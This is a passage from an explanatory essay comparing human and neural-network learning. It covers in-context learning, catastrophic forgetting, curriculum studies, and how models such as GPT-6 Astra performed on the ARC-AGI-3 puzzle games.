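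The difference in speed between people and networks is less certain than the difference in how well they generalised. Other settings might have made fine-tuning faster, and the researchers excluded the 18 people who had not learned the statements well enough. People also took the test soon after learning, with only some arithmetic in between, so they may still have had the ranking in mind. If so, their learning was closer to in-context learning than to fine-tuning. The experiment does not show how much they would have remembered a month later.

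### Fast learning can leave less behind

In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) studied what happens when one network can learn in both ways. In one task, each coloured animal belongs at a particular place on a five-by-five grid. For example, the colour might determine the column and the animal the row. The learner sees where 9 of the 25 combinations go and has to place the other 16.

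A network that learned only by changing its weights could memorise the nine examples but failed on the other animals. The researchers then trained a network on 12,000 puzzles of this kind. When given nine examples from a new puzzle as input, it placed nearly all the other animals correctly without any change to its weights. It gained this ability through many slow weight changes during training, and children may similarly need years of experience before they can learn quickly.

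But when a network learns in context, its weights may change very little. In the earlier zebra example, the weight changes in proportion to the error. The first labelled zebra raised it by 0.05 because the estimate was only 0.5. If examples in the input had already brought the estimate to 0.99, the weight would have risen by only 0.001. The network would answer correctly with those examples in its input, but its weights would store little of what it needs to answer without them.

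Russin and colleagues confirmed this by randomly blocking the network's access to the examples in its input. The more they blocked, the more slowly the network learned and the more mistakes it made. But it remembered more when they later tested it without examples. In experiments, people similarly learn simple associations more slowly when they have to keep more of them in mind at once, but remember them better afterwards.

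How varied the examples are also affects whether a learner relies on memory or on a rule. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, showed people a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers. The correct answer was always the number three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. People didn't know this at first, but found out the correct number after every trial. They could discover the rule or memorise which number went with which picture.

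Some groups saw a different picture on each of 150 trials. Others saw a few pictures repeatedly, and at the extreme a single picture appeared on 139 of the 150 trials. Afterwards, one test used new pictures, which could be solved only by applying the rule. Another used familiar pictures but removed the match from the ring, so the answer had to come from memory. Guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

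| Training | People, new pictures | People, from memory | Networks, new pictures | Networks, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different picture every time | 86% | 7% | 100% | about 10% |
| Mostly one picture | 17% | 97% | about 10% | nearly 100% |

The small transformers in the study showed almost the same pattern as people. When half the trials had varied pictures and half had repeated ones, in random order, 34% of people and 62% of networks learned both the rule and the pictures.

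This is good evidence that variety and repetition affect people and transformers in similar ways, but not that they learn equally fast. The networks started from random weights and trained for 5,000 steps of 128 examples each, or 640,000 examples, while each person saw 150. People's 97% score on memory is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the questions were about the same picture.

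The order of the trials affected people and networks differently. People who had the varied trials first applied the rule to new pictures better than people who had the repeated trials first, and they remembered the familiar pictures just as well. The networks forgot whatever they had learned in the first half of training as they learned from the second.

### Why large changes to the weights are risky

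This kind of loss is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* explains that a network has a limited set of connections, and the weights that solve a new task may not solve an old one.

Training a network on one task after another can make it forget the first, even when some weights would solve both. Suppose a unit multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the output should be 1. In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the output should be 0. Weights of 0 and 1 solve both tasks. But if both weights start at 0 and gradient descent trains the unit on task A until the output is correct, both weights rise to 0.5. Training on task B then lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second at 0.5, so the output for task A drops to 0.5.

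If the unit fully learns A and then B again, the output for A ends at 0.75. After a third round it is 0.875, and it continues towards 1. Alternating between the tasks leads to weights that work for both, which is why engineers normally shuffle their training data. Making one large change to the weights for every new experience would keep undoing earlier learning, as it did with the zebra and the tiger.

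The theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland and his co-authors proposed in 1995, holds that the fast-learning hippocampus protects the slow-learning cortex from this. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that, because the hippocampus stores particular experiences, it also lets the brain go back to one and use it for a purpose that did not exist at the time, as their models did with retrieved documents. The evidence is mixed, as damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas has impaired latent learning in some experiments but not in others.

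A language model's input does part of what the hippocampus does, since it holds new information without changing the weights. But the model has no automatic replay that gradually moves this information into the weights. Developers have to choose what to train on and mix it with enough older material to prevent forgetting.

People sometimes benefit from the kind of practice that makes networks forget. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) had people sort pictures of trees by trial and error under two rules, one for each of two gardens. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, which reanalyses the data, reports that the trees varied in how leafy and how branchy they were. Only the leaves mattered in one garden, and only the branches in the other. Some people practised in one garden for a long time before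 moving to the other, while others switched between them at random.

In a final test that mixed the two gardens, the people who had practised them separately did better. They had a more accurate idea of the boundary for each garden, and the irrelevant feature influenced them less. Networks trained on one garden at a time forgot the first garden. They forgot less if they had already learned to represent the trees without labels, so unlabelled experience may help a learner keep what it knows as well as learn quickly.

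Later studies show a less sharp contrast between people and networks. In *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, both people and networks did badly when practice came in separate blocks. The task had a single rule that combined two features, so practising one part at a time may have hidden how the parts fitted together. Practice in separate blocks seems to help people when they are learning separate tasks.

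People can also overwrite what they have learned. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) had 305 people learn where imaginary plants grew on a ring in summer and in winter. For every plant in the first set, the winter place was a fixed angle from the summer one, such as 120° clockwise. A second set of plants followed either the same rule or one that differed by 30° or 180°. For each person, a matching network went through the same trials.

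People and networks learned the second set faster when its rule was similar to the first. But when they returned to the first set, those whose rules differed by 30° were more likely to apply the wrong rule than those whose rules differed by 180°. The networks in the 30° group lost the first rule completely. Some people reused one rule for everything, which helped them learn quickly but made them mix up the rules later. Others kept the plants separate and avoided the confusion, but they learned the second set more slowly and were worse at predicting the winter place of a plant they had never had feedback on.

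### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize, is a current test of how quickly a model can learn something new. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, so a program that wins by trying everything scores badly.

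When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra then reached 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

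The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains. In July, OpenAI found that the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% without changing its weights. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

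This resembles what happened when Lampinen and colleagues put earlier experiences back into a model's input. GPT-5.6 Sol could draw useful conclusions about a game but had to work them out again after every move, so its low score in the standard setup was partly due to poor memory. But memory can't explain all of the later improvement, because scores in the standard setup also rose from under 1% to about 70% in eight months.

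The number of actions they need is the best evidence that the newer models learn quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

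The model also made its own summaries, as the most successful people did in the chess experiment. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules of the game and its next moves in a compact notation that it invented while playing. The models that Han and McClelland tested did well only when the researchers provided such a summary.

Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the result, because ARC Prize used games that it had not published. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the same precaution for the earlier ARC tests. But the model could still have practised on similar games. Anyone can play 25 other ARC games online, and a developer could build many more like them for training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and any of these could have taught it general ways to explore a game.

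Within a game, GPT-6 Astra learned from fewer actions than most people needed, and its broad earlier training made this possible. People also depend on earlier experience, as Dubey and colleagues showed by disguising the objects in a simple video game. Astra's result shows that a trained network can match people at learning one more game, but not that it could have acquired this ability from as little experience as a person has had.

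The action count also leaves out the thinking between actions. A run through the hidden games cost about $19,000 in the adapted setup and $26,000 in the standard one, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game. Byrnes would want to count any moves the model tried out in its reasoning, though people think between moves too. The cost of thinking doesn't matter for this test, because it measures how much a player needs to interact with a game.

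The games are much simpler than most jobs. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and well-defined goals, and it doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Everything a player needs to know about a game fits into a fairly short record. Patel's argument about further skills concerns work such as law and office administration, where people build on what they learned months or years earlier.

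ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether players retain what they learn. Someone who has worked out a game can usually still play it the next day. A model with unchanged weights can do so only if its input includes its notes or a record of the first session. Developers could instead fine-tune the model on its notes, but if the results of the reversal experiments apply here, it might then be able to use the rules only in the form in which it wrote them down.
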